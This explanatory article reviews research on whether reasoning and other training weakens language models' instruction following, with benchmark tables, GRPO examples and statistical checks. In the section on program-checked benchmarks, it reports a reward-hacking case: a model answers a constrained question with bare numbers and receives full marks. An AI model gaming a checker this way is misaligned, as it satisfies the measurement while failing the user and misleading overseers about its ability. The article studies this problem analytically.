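# When Training Language Models for Other Goals Weakens Instruction Following

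## What counts as following instructions, and what else are models trained to do?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what someone asks, including every stated condition on how to do it. The instructions may come from a user or from an operator, a business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, and also to reason correctly, avoid harm, finish tasks and please readers. Often all of these improve together, but researchers have also reported cases where a gain in one came with a loss in another. For example, a model may get better at mathematics but worse at keeping to a word limit.

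Suppose a user writes that pencils cost 2 dollars for a pack of three and asks what 12 pencils cost, adding that the response must contain no commas and must end with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" The question about the price is the *request*, the task to be done. The two conditions on the response are *constraints*. One model replies, "Twelve pencils make four packs, so they cost 8 dollars. Any other questions?" This gives the right price and ends with the required phrase but contains a comma. Another model replies, "The pencils cost 6 dollars. Any other questions?" This meets both constraints but gives the wrong price. Which failure is worse depends on the user. The comma matters to someone who feeds the response into a program that splits text at commas, but not to someone who just reads the answer.

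Both constraints come from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tests models by attaching conditions like these to maths problems.

### The training stages and what each one rewards

Developers usually train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Nothing in this stage rewards the model for following instructions. A model that has only been pretrained might respond to the pencil question with a second pencil question, because worksheets often list similar questions one after another.

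In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. It learns to follow word limits only to the extent that the examples contain word limits and responses that follow them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) credits OpenAI's use of RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 with laying the foundation of instruction following in language models. RLHF rewards approval, which depends on accuracy, tone, thoroughness, harmlessness and, to the extent that raters check for it, obedience to instructions. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO),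 trains the language model on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

The last stage in many current recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each response and assigns the reward. In maths RLVR, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In instruction RLVR, it checks explicit constraints, such as a ban on commas. Some developers instead apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Fu and colleagues note that this became popular after the Chinese lab DeepSeek succeeded with it.

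Training a model for other goals during these stages does not have to weaken its instruction following. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) lists scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3. On IFEval, a test of explicit constraints, it scored 72.8 after SFT, 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 after RLVR. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 76.2, 84.3 and 87.6. Both scores rose at every stage, though this is only one model trained with one well-tuned recipe.

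A reward has to become a change in the model somehow, and a widely used method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. The training program samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes for each an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the method compares each response's reward with the group's mean, it doesn't need a separate model to estimate the expected reward.

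The table below scores four responses to the pencil question under two rewards. The maths reward is 1 for the right price and 0 otherwise. The constraint reward is the share of constraints met, which is how *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for instruction RLVR.

| Response | Maths reward | Advantage | Constraint reward | Advantage |
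|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars, both constraints met | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 dollars, stray comma | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 6 dollars, both constraints met | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 dollars, stray comma | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The maths rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The constraint rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Training on the maths reward therefore makes the correct response with the stray comma more likely, while training on the constraint reward makes it less likely. The reverse is true of the wrong response that follows the constraints. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a half-point gap in the constraint column produces advantages as large as a full-point gap in the maths column. If all four responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

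### Measuring instruction following

The simplest tests use constraints that a short program can verify. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 constraint templates, each with its own checking function. When a prompt carries several constraints, researchers can score the response in two ways. Writing I(C_i) = 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it does not, Fu and colleagues define:

Hard accuracy = I(C_1) × I(C_2) × … × I(C_n)

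Soft accuracy = [I(C_1) + I(C_2) + … + I(C_n)] / n

Hard accuracy is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, while soft accuracy is the share of constraints it meets. A benchmark's overall score is the average over all prompts. The pencil response with the right price and a stray comma gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.5 for soft accuracy. The response with the wrong price gets 1 on both, because Fu and colleagues score the maths separately.

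The choice between soft and hard accuracy matters more when prompts contain more constraints. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, its soft accuracy is 80%. On prompts with three constraints, its hard accuracy is only about 51%, because it must meet all three.

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 templates, and built a new test, IFBench, to find out. It adds 58 new constraints to 300 prompts from previously unreleased real conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Some constraints involve simple counting or formatting, while others are awkward, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,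 scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret that gap as overfitting to IFEval. This is plausible, but they also chose constraints for being hard, so the gap doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. In a cleaner experiment, they kept the templates the same and changed only the numbers, for instance training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range, so at least part of a high score can come from familiarity with particular versions of a constraint.

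IFBench scores have since risen considerably. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on *IFBench Benchmark*, a page run by the independent testing organisation Artificial Analysis, listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, with Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 tied at 82.9%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these figures come from 294 single-turn questions, each attempted five times. They measure accuracy per prompt in "loose" mode, in which the checker also tests the response without its first or last line and without asterisks, so that a stray greeting doesn't make an otherwise correct response fail.

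All three models were out by June 2026, but none of them led on general ability then. Claude Fable 5 did, and it scored 63.5% on IFBench, according to figures that Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026) attributes to Artificial Analysis. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, had reported a similar mismatch in May. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index, but it and two other leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that gains from training on coding and tool use tend to carry over to other tasks, but rarely to precise instruction following.

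Ai2 also wrote that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the overall index "due to saturation", saying it no longer separated frontier models well enough. That seems inconsistent with the gap of about 20 points between the best score and that of the strongest general model. Either way, the IFBench ranking is a poor guide to which model is most capable.

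The reason is that the program checks only the constraint. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question well when asked without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full marks. More generally, high constraint scores can hide poor answers, and training can make this problem worse. Program checks also leave out any condition that is hard to express in code, such as using a friendly tone or staying within the topics that a company's support desk covers.

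Rubric-based tests are meant to fill this gap. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. Yoon and colleagues use three such tests, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose criteria cover both the constraints and the quality of the answer. The distinction between hard and soft scores applies here too. On AdvancedIF, the small model Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, passed 77.8% of individual criteria, but its overall pass rate was 41.1%.

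Tripathi and colleagues at the customer-service company Yellow.ai took a similar approach to operators' instructions. They gave 13 models from 2025 or earlier 600 customer queries, along with rules on scope, format, tone and procedure for five kinds of support agent. A judge model counted broken rules and scored factual accuracy separately. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were both 86% accurate, but GPT-4.1-mini broke 1,077 rules and Claude 4 Sonnet broke 731. This is a useful example of how much equally accurate models can differ in following instructions, but the exact counts are less trustworthy because the judge was Claude 4 Sonnet itself. It did, however, rate two GPT-5 models as better at following the rules than itself.

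Judge models cost more than programs, and their verdicts can depend on which judge is used. Tripathi and colleagues also point to earlier work in which engaging writing led judge models to miss broken instructions, a mistake a program would not make.

### What "trade-off" can mean

Researchers call it a trade-off when one score rises and another falls. This pattern can have very different causes, and the cause determines what a developer should do about it.

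Sometimes no response can meet both goals. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once, but a usable recipe has to repeat words. Many models write a proper recipe and break the rule, while models trained with instruction RLVR tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. Training can change which goal a model favors, and it could teach the model to point out the conflict, but it can't produce a good recipe that also follows the rule.

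The pencil question is different because one response can meet both goals: "Twelve pencils make four packs and cost 8 dollars. Any other questions?" If a model stops giving responses like that after maths training, the decline is a side effect of the training recipe (the data, the reward, or the way the optimiser applied it) rather than a conflict between the goals. A different recipe might avoid the decline, which can be tested by training the same starting model with each recipe and comparing the results.

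A score can also drop because of the test, even if the model follows instructions as well as before. For example, a model trained to open with a friendly line would fail any constraint on how a response must begin under strict checking, but could still pass under loose checking, which also tries the response without its first line. Scores can also mislead when the test covers different subjects from the training. Fu and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning scored lower than their ordinary counterparts on IFEval and FollowBench. But those tests contain general tasks and the models had trained mostly on maths, so some of the drop might have come from the unfamiliar material. For that reason, the researchers built a test out of maths problems.

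A chart can help distinguish a real conflict between goals from a bad training recipe. The horizontal axis shows constraint satisfaction, the vertical axis shows response quality, and each dot is a model that someone has trained from the same starting point. The Pareto frontier is the line through the models for which no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. It slopes down to the right. A developer whose model is on the frontier can move along it, but each gain on one measure comes with a loss on the other. A developer whose model is below the frontier can improve both measures at once by switching recipes.

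Yoon and colleagues produced a small version of this chart with Qwen3-1.7B. Before training, the model met the constraints on 22.2% of IFBench prompts, and a judge model rated its answers 3.98 out of 10. Ordinary instruction RLVR raised constraint satisfaction to 41.4% but lowered quality to 2.16. The researchers then gradually strengthened the KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the earlier version. Quality rose and constraint satisfaction fell, until quality was back at 3.98 and constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%. On this evidence alone, the two goals seem to conflict directly.

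But the researchers also tried another recipe, which gives a bonus to responses that remain about as probable, as answers to the bare request, as the original model's own. It reached 28.8% on constraints with quality at 4.01. At that level of quality, ordinary instruction RLVR fell almost 6 points short of the frontier, whatever penalty the researchers set. The new recipe was still far below 41.4% at that setting. Because the frontier marks only the best results so far, the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a better recipe would close.

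## Does training a model to reason make it worse at following instructions?

The effect depends largely on how the model learns to reason. Models that imitate another model's worked solutions often become much worse at following instructions, while those trained with reinforcement learning on their own attempts usually lose little or nothing. One experiment from 2025 reported losses from both methods, but most were too small to distinguish from chance.

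### The MathIF benchmark

That experiment used MathIF, a test that Fu and colleagues built from maths problems and published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Each of its 420 prompts combines a problem from one of five sources, ranging from the grade-school questions of GSM8K to the competition problems of AIME, with one, two or three constraints. The 15 types of constraint cover the response's length, language, wording and format, and how it begins or ends. A program can check all of them. The researchers removed incompatible combinations of constraints and checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its problem.

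Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of working (a thinking trace) before the answer. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.71% of prompts. Qwen3-32B, though more than twice as large, did so on 43.81%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 9.05%. Compliance was lower on harder problems. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73.33% of the GSM8K prompts but only 18.33% of the AIME prompts.

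These low scores don't show that reasoning training weakened instruction following, because there are no scores from before that training to compare them with. The ranking also doesn't support the idea that models follow instructions less well as they reason better. Models that were better at maths were mostly better at following constraints too, with a correlation of about 0.77 between hard accuracy and maths accuracy on the plain problems across the 23 models. Some of that correlation exists because stronger models tend to be better at everything, so reasoning training could still weaken instruction following even though the two scores tend to rise together.

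Responses that got the maths right and met the constraints were also rarer than responses that did only one of the two. The researchers took this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other, but the same pattern appears without any conflict whenever both kinds of success are uncommon. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36.43% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22.14% of them. If the two were independent, about 8% of its responses would do both, 28% would only get the maths right, and 14% would only meet the constraints.

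A more solid finding is that adding constraints to the prompt made 21 of the 23 models worse at maths. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.86% to 31.67%, while Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.62% to 70.00%. This matters to anyone who adds a formatting rule to a hard question. However, it shows how a prompt affects a model that is already trained, and it would be true even if maths training had no effect on instruction following. To learn what training does, researchers have to test the same model before and after it.

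### Maths training on four small models

Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test on four Qwen2.5 base models. Two were general-purpose and two came from the Qwen2.5-Math series, and each pair had one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained the models on problems from DeepScaler, a set of about 40,000 maths questions.

For SFT, the researchers had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write solutions, and kept 18,000 that reached the right answer without running too long. For reinforcement learning (RL), they used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. They compared SFT alone, SFT followed by RL, and RL alone. They also tried a version of RL with a "format reward" of an extra 0.1 for using the special markers that separate the thinking trace from the answer.

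In the table, the first percentage in each cell is hard accuracy on MathIF, and the second is average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 / 1.21 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 12.54 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.95 / 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 / 13.59 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.62 / 32.82 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 14.52 / 24.80 |
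| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 / 18.91 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 7.14 / 24.71 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.62 / 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 / 20.68 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 8.57 / 40.65 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

Qwen2.5-7B shows the clearest pattern. SFT cut its hard accuracy in half, and RL alone cut it by a third, while its maths accuracy roughly doubled. With the format reward, hard accuracy ended close to its starting level, but the model gained less in maths. Hard accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons that didn't involve the format reward. Fu and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes models more capable but less obedient, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on rewards, attributes the RL result to a reward that doesn't account for obedience.

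### Are the drops larger than chance?

Some of these drops are tiny. When SFT took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 9.28% to 7.86%, the number of prompts on which it met every constraint went from 39 to 33. With a slightly different set of 420 prompts, or another random sample of responses, the numbers would have come out differently. The standard error measures how much. For a score p on n prompts, it is:

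Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the score before training and 1.3 for the score after. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.9 points. The drop was 1.4 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

The evidence for a drop is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B. It lost 8.1 points after SFT (standard error 2.2), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. After RL alone it lost 5.5 points (standard error 2.3), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points. The benefit of the format reward is less certain, because its 4.0-point gain over ordinary RL (standard error 2.3) could be due to chance.

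Pooling the other three models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the result much. Before training, they met every constraint on 122 of 1,260 prompts. They did so on 100 after SFT, 99 after SFT and RL, and 108 after RL alone. None of these drops reaches two standard errors.

There are a few reasons to take the smaller drops somewhat more seriously than this suggests:

- All the models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive than this calculation.
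- Soft accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons too. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it went from 27.26% to 20.44% after SFT and RL, which is more than two standard errors.
- Twelve drops out of 12 looks like more than luck. But each base model's starting score appears in three of the comparisons, so a single lucky starting score would produce three "drops".

On the other hand, these standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, and one result per recipe is not enough to estimate it.

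My larger worry is that the experiment didn't include any models that already follow instructions well, which developers care more about. The base models already failed at least 84% of the prompts, and a model can pass a few by accident, e.g. when a response of ordinary length happens to fit a word limit. A score of 8% may be close to what a model gets by ignoring constraints. If so, Qwen2.5-7B lost most of the little ability it had, and the other three had almost none to lose.

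### Chat models and the reasoning models built from them

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models that followed instructions fairly well with reasoning models that other developers had made from them by distillation. Here, distillation means SFT on the thinking traces and answers of a stronger reasoning model, the "teacher". The table gives the IFEval scores for both groups.

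| Chat model | IFEval | Reasoning model built from it | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.84 | OpenThinker-7B | 34.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.26 | OpenThinker-32B | 54.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.26 | s1.1-32B | 37.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.83 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.89 |

Sampling error can't explain these gaps. The smallest drop is 13 points, and the standard error of each difference is below 3 points because IFEval has 541 prompts. The largest drop, for s1.1-32B, is 40 points, or 52% of the original score. (The paper's text gives this as a 47.38% decrease, which doesn't match its table.) Similar IFEval drops, of 12 to 23 points in three model pairs, led Fu and colleagues to build MathIF. One of those pairs was also Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its distilled version.

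So these distilled models really are worse at following instructions than the chat models they came from. It is much harder to say which part of the distillation is responsible, because several things changed at once:

- **The data.** Reasoning datasets lean heavily towards maths, code and science. If few of the examples contain constraints, nothing in the training maintains the skill of following them.
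- **The teacher.** A student model copies its teacher's habits along with its reasoning. If the teacher is careless about formatting, the student learns that too.
- **The training method.** SFT can overwrite existing behavior whatever the subject of the data.
- **The thinking trace.** The distilled model writes a long text before it answers and the chat model doesn't.

Training probably weakened s1.1-32B in general, rather than its instruction following in particular. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, fell from 67.07 to 43.77, and the share of harmful requests it refused on one safety test fell from 95% to 49%. A model that got worse at so many things would likely get worse at following instructions too.

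R1-Distill-Llama-70B's MMLU-Pro score rose slightly, from 70.54 to 71.57, but its IFEval score fell by 13 points. Its score on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a separate benchmark, fell from 85.36 to 71.94. General damage can't account for this pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe a response in which the model understood the request and gave five sensible steps, but added an extra "the" to the exact phrase it had to end with. They blame the thinking process, during which they believe the model concentrates on the content of a request and neglects its formatting rules.

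They could not run the same comparison for models trained with large-scale RL, because the developers hadn't released the intermediate versions. One of these models, QwQ-32B, scored 75.60 on IFEval, close to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and far above both distilled models of the same size. Because QwQ-32B's starting point isn't known, this only hints that RL does less harm.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

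A controlled experiment by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, supports the hint. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems. They trained two versions to imitate solutions by Qwen3-32B, one on solutions with a thinking trace and the other on solutions without. They trained the third with GRPO, using only the correct final answers.

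| Model | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| SFT on solutions with thinking | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT on solutions without thinking | 77.2 | 41.4 |
| RL | 87.8 | 70.0 |

The RL version gained the most in maths and lost nothing on IFEval, while both SFT versions lost about 27 points. Since the base model and the problems were the same, this is the best evidence that the training method affects instruction following. It also suggests that the long thinking trace isn't the main cause here, because the SFT model trained on solutions without one lost just as much.

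Imitation may do more damage because SFT makes every token of the teacher's solution more likely, including its phrasing, layout and verbal tics. RL instead trains on the model's own solutions. If solutions with and without commas are correct equally often, a maths reward won't systematically push the model towards or away from using commas.

Huan and colleagues found that on IFEval prompts, the token probabilities of the SFT model without thinking had moved about 15 times as far from the base model's as the RL model's had (a KL divergence of 0.283 compared with 0.019). One prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. In the RL model's response, 14 tokens had changed rank compared with the base model's preferences. The SFT model with thinking had 158 such tokens in its response, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which are useful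 in a maths solution but not in an email.

Part of the harm probably comes from training on a different model's responses. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that SFT on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the IFEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11.5 points. But in the same experiments, SFT on a model's own correct responses also caused noticeable forgetting, so some of the harm seems to come from SFT itself.

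These results don't show that RL is always safe. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already had instruction training, on maths problems from the same source. On many tasks outside maths, RL moved the two models in opposite directions. SFT hurt Gemma on every kind of task outside maths but hurt Qwen on only some, perhaps because the solutions used for training came from another Qwen model. The result for Qwen3-14B-Base may therefore be partly due to the choice of model.

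### Newer and larger models

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating the MathIF experiment in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They applied maths RLVR to Qwen3-8B-Base and tested it on 290 of the MathIF prompts, with 16 responses to each. Maths accuracy rose from 35.9% to 47.2%. The share of responses that met every constraint barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%, and average success on IFEval rose. The share that got the maths right and also met every constraint, which is what a user wants, rose from 9.4% to 11.8%. That is about what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

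This contradicts the drop that Fu and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-7B after RL alone. The newer model started from a higher score, so its score had more room to fall, and 16 responses per prompt make the measurement less noisy. But Wei and colleagues trained the model only once, and used a different and smaller set of problems. The earlier drop could be a fluke, or it could be real but specific to that model and training recipe.

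Results for a model that already follows instructions are similar, although the training was light. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), GRPO on the easy GSM8K problems raised the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 59.89 to 60.81, a difference of five prompts. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning also barely changed. Since training changed the model so little, it's not surprising that it still followed instructions about as well as before.

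A harder test comes from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that went through much heavier training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published scores for each stage:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on thousands of conversational reasoning examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| RL on reasoning and general data | 79.8 | 83.3 |

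Reasoning RL raised the model's AIME score by 15 points and left its IFEval score unchanged. Its IFEval score rose later, when the developers mixed in general data, and its maths score didn't fall. The table also shows that the second SFT stage raised both scores, so SFT doesn't have to be harmful. The content of the examples matters as well as the training method. A sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reasoning RL and scored only 46.6 on IFEval. Without a score for the pretrained model, we can't tell whether RL weakened its instruction following or never taught it to follow instructions.

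Sometimes the answer depends on the language of the test. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an RL stage that raised a model's score on the MATH benchmark by 36 points and its English IFEval score by 16, while its score on a Hindi version of IFEval fell from 52.71 to 50.59. The Hindi drop is small and could be noise, but developers who test only in English could miss such a loss.

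The most recent large example is Rufus-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from Amazon. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained it with SFT, then with RL for reasoning, coding and instruction following, in that order. Just before the instruction-following stage, it already scored 90.5 on IFEval and 63.8 on the harder IFBench, compared with 83.0 and 33.6 for the official chat version of the same base model. The stage-by-stage results don't include an IFEval score from before reasoning RL, so that stage may have caused a small loss. But the team also tried starting instruction training directly after SFT, and the gains from it were larger when reasoning RL came first.

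## Does thinking before answering make a model lose track of the instruction?

Thinking before answering affects which constraints a model meets more than how many it meets. It tends to help with constraints that require counting or planning and to hurt with those that a single wrong character can break. On average, most of the models tested so far do slightly worse when they think first. But some models restate a constraint while breaking it, so it is often wrong to say they lost track of the instruction.

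To isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, researchers have to compare the same model's responses with and without it. Comparing distilled models with the chat models they came from isn't enough, because their weights differ too.

### Asking models to reason first

The simplest way to make a model think before answering is with a prompt. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on each instruction twice. The first time, the model responded directly. The second time, the prompt told it to think step by step about the constraints after the label "THINK:" and then respond after "ANSWER:". The instructions came from IFEval and from ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 harder instructions in which some constraints depend on others. The score was the share of constraints met.

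Reasoning before answering lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models with itemised results, and the median change was a drop of about 6 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell the most, from 75.2 to 59.0, and only Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct improved, from 53.0 to 56.4. Every model did worse on ComplexBench, where DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.1 points and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 10. The version Li and colleagues published at NeurIPS covers more than 20 models and reports the same pattern.

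These numbers may overstate the harm, for two reasons. First, the reasoning prompt is longer and adds its own format, so the model has more instructions to follow. Second, when Li and colleagues instead compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its built-in thinking version, the IFEval score fell from 90.6 to 90.2, a difference of about three constraints.

The scoring may also have been too harsh. In one of the paper's examples, Claude had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku had no commas, but the thinking before it did, and the researchers recorded a failure. Elsewhere they say they scored only the answer, so it's unclear how many other failures were recorded for the same reason.

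Li and colleagues also read all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. One prompt called for a cover letter that ended with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Claude added a full stop when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it wrote that nothing could follow the number and left the full stop out.

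Reasoning made instruction following worse when the model focused on content and missed a mechanical rule, or when it added something helpful that nobody had asked for. In one example, Claude had to repeat a request for a hotel advert and then write the advert, all without commas. When it reasoned first, it copied one sentence too many, and that sentence contained a comma.

The researchers tried four remedies:

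- **Worked examples.** They put corrected examples of past failures in the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5 to 87.4 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 77.3 to 44.5.
- **Self-reflection.** The model checked its response against the constraints and could revise it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.7 to 74.3, well above its 63.6 without reasoning. But this takes a second pass, and it made most models worse on ComplexBench.
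- **Letting the model choose.** The model decided from the instruction whether to reason. It chose to reason too often, but this still helped every model on ComplexBench.
- **Letting a classifier choose.** A second model, trained separately for each model tested, predicted whether reasoning would help. Li and colleagues found this the most consistent remedy.

On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models scored higher when never asked to reason than with the classifier. The comparison is rough, because the researchers trained each classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Seven of the 13 scored higher with self-reflection than without reasoning. So for simple constraints, checking a draft seems more useful than thinking beforehand, at least for models that can find their own mistakes.

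### Switching built-in thinking on and off

Some models let users switch thinking on or off, which allows a cleaner experiment. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval in both modes, with the same weights and user prompts. The only difference was an empty thinking block, which the software inserts before the response to turn thinking off. The checker scored only the final answer, so commas in the thinking trace didn't violate an instruction to avoid commas. Senthil Kumar then repeated the test on four of Tencent's Hunyuan models.

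The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint. The last column gives the share of prompts that went from pass to fail or vice versa.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 10.2% |
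| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 24.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 21.6% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 23.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 18.9% |

Thinking slightly lowered the average score of every Qwen3 model and raised it for three of the four Hunyuan models, but none of these changes is clearly larger than chance. With thinking, Qwen3-1.7B passed 45 prompts it had failed without it and failed 64 it had passed. If each of those 109 changes were a coin toss, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence for the other eight models is similar or weaker. The drop in all five Qwen3 models suggests a small real effect, but the models are closely related and answered the same prompts, so their results aren't independent.

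The number of switches is more striking than the averages, though some switching would happen anyway. A prompt the model barely passes might fail after any small change, such as a reworded first sentence. The experiment didn't measure how often such changes cause switches, so the switches alone don't show that thinking matters.

Better evidence comes from the types of constraint that changed. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three groups:

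- **Planning** (5 types) covers rules about the whole response, such as a word count or how often a letter appears.
- **Precision** (9 types) covers rules about exact form, such as no commas, all lowercase, or a fixed last sentence.
- **Neutral** (11 types) covers everything else.

Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points for precision constraints. This is weak evidence on its own, because Senthil Kumar sorted the constraint types into these groups after seeing which had improved and which had got worse. The Hunyuan models are a better test because the groups were already fixed. With thinking, all four improved on planning, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on precision, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. If the Qwen3 pattern came from noise, it would be unlikely to recur in all four Hunyuan models.

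However, it doesn't hold for every example. Li and colleagues report that reasoning hurts models' ability to follow word limits and can help them include closing phrases, but Senthil Kumar found the opposite for both. Li and colleagues picked their examples by hand and used a different way of making models reason, so Senthil Kumar's averages are probably the better guide.

A model can also keep reasoning with thinking switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Any leftover reasoning would make the measured effect of thinking smaller, though this matters less on IFEval, where the typical response was under 200 words in either mode.

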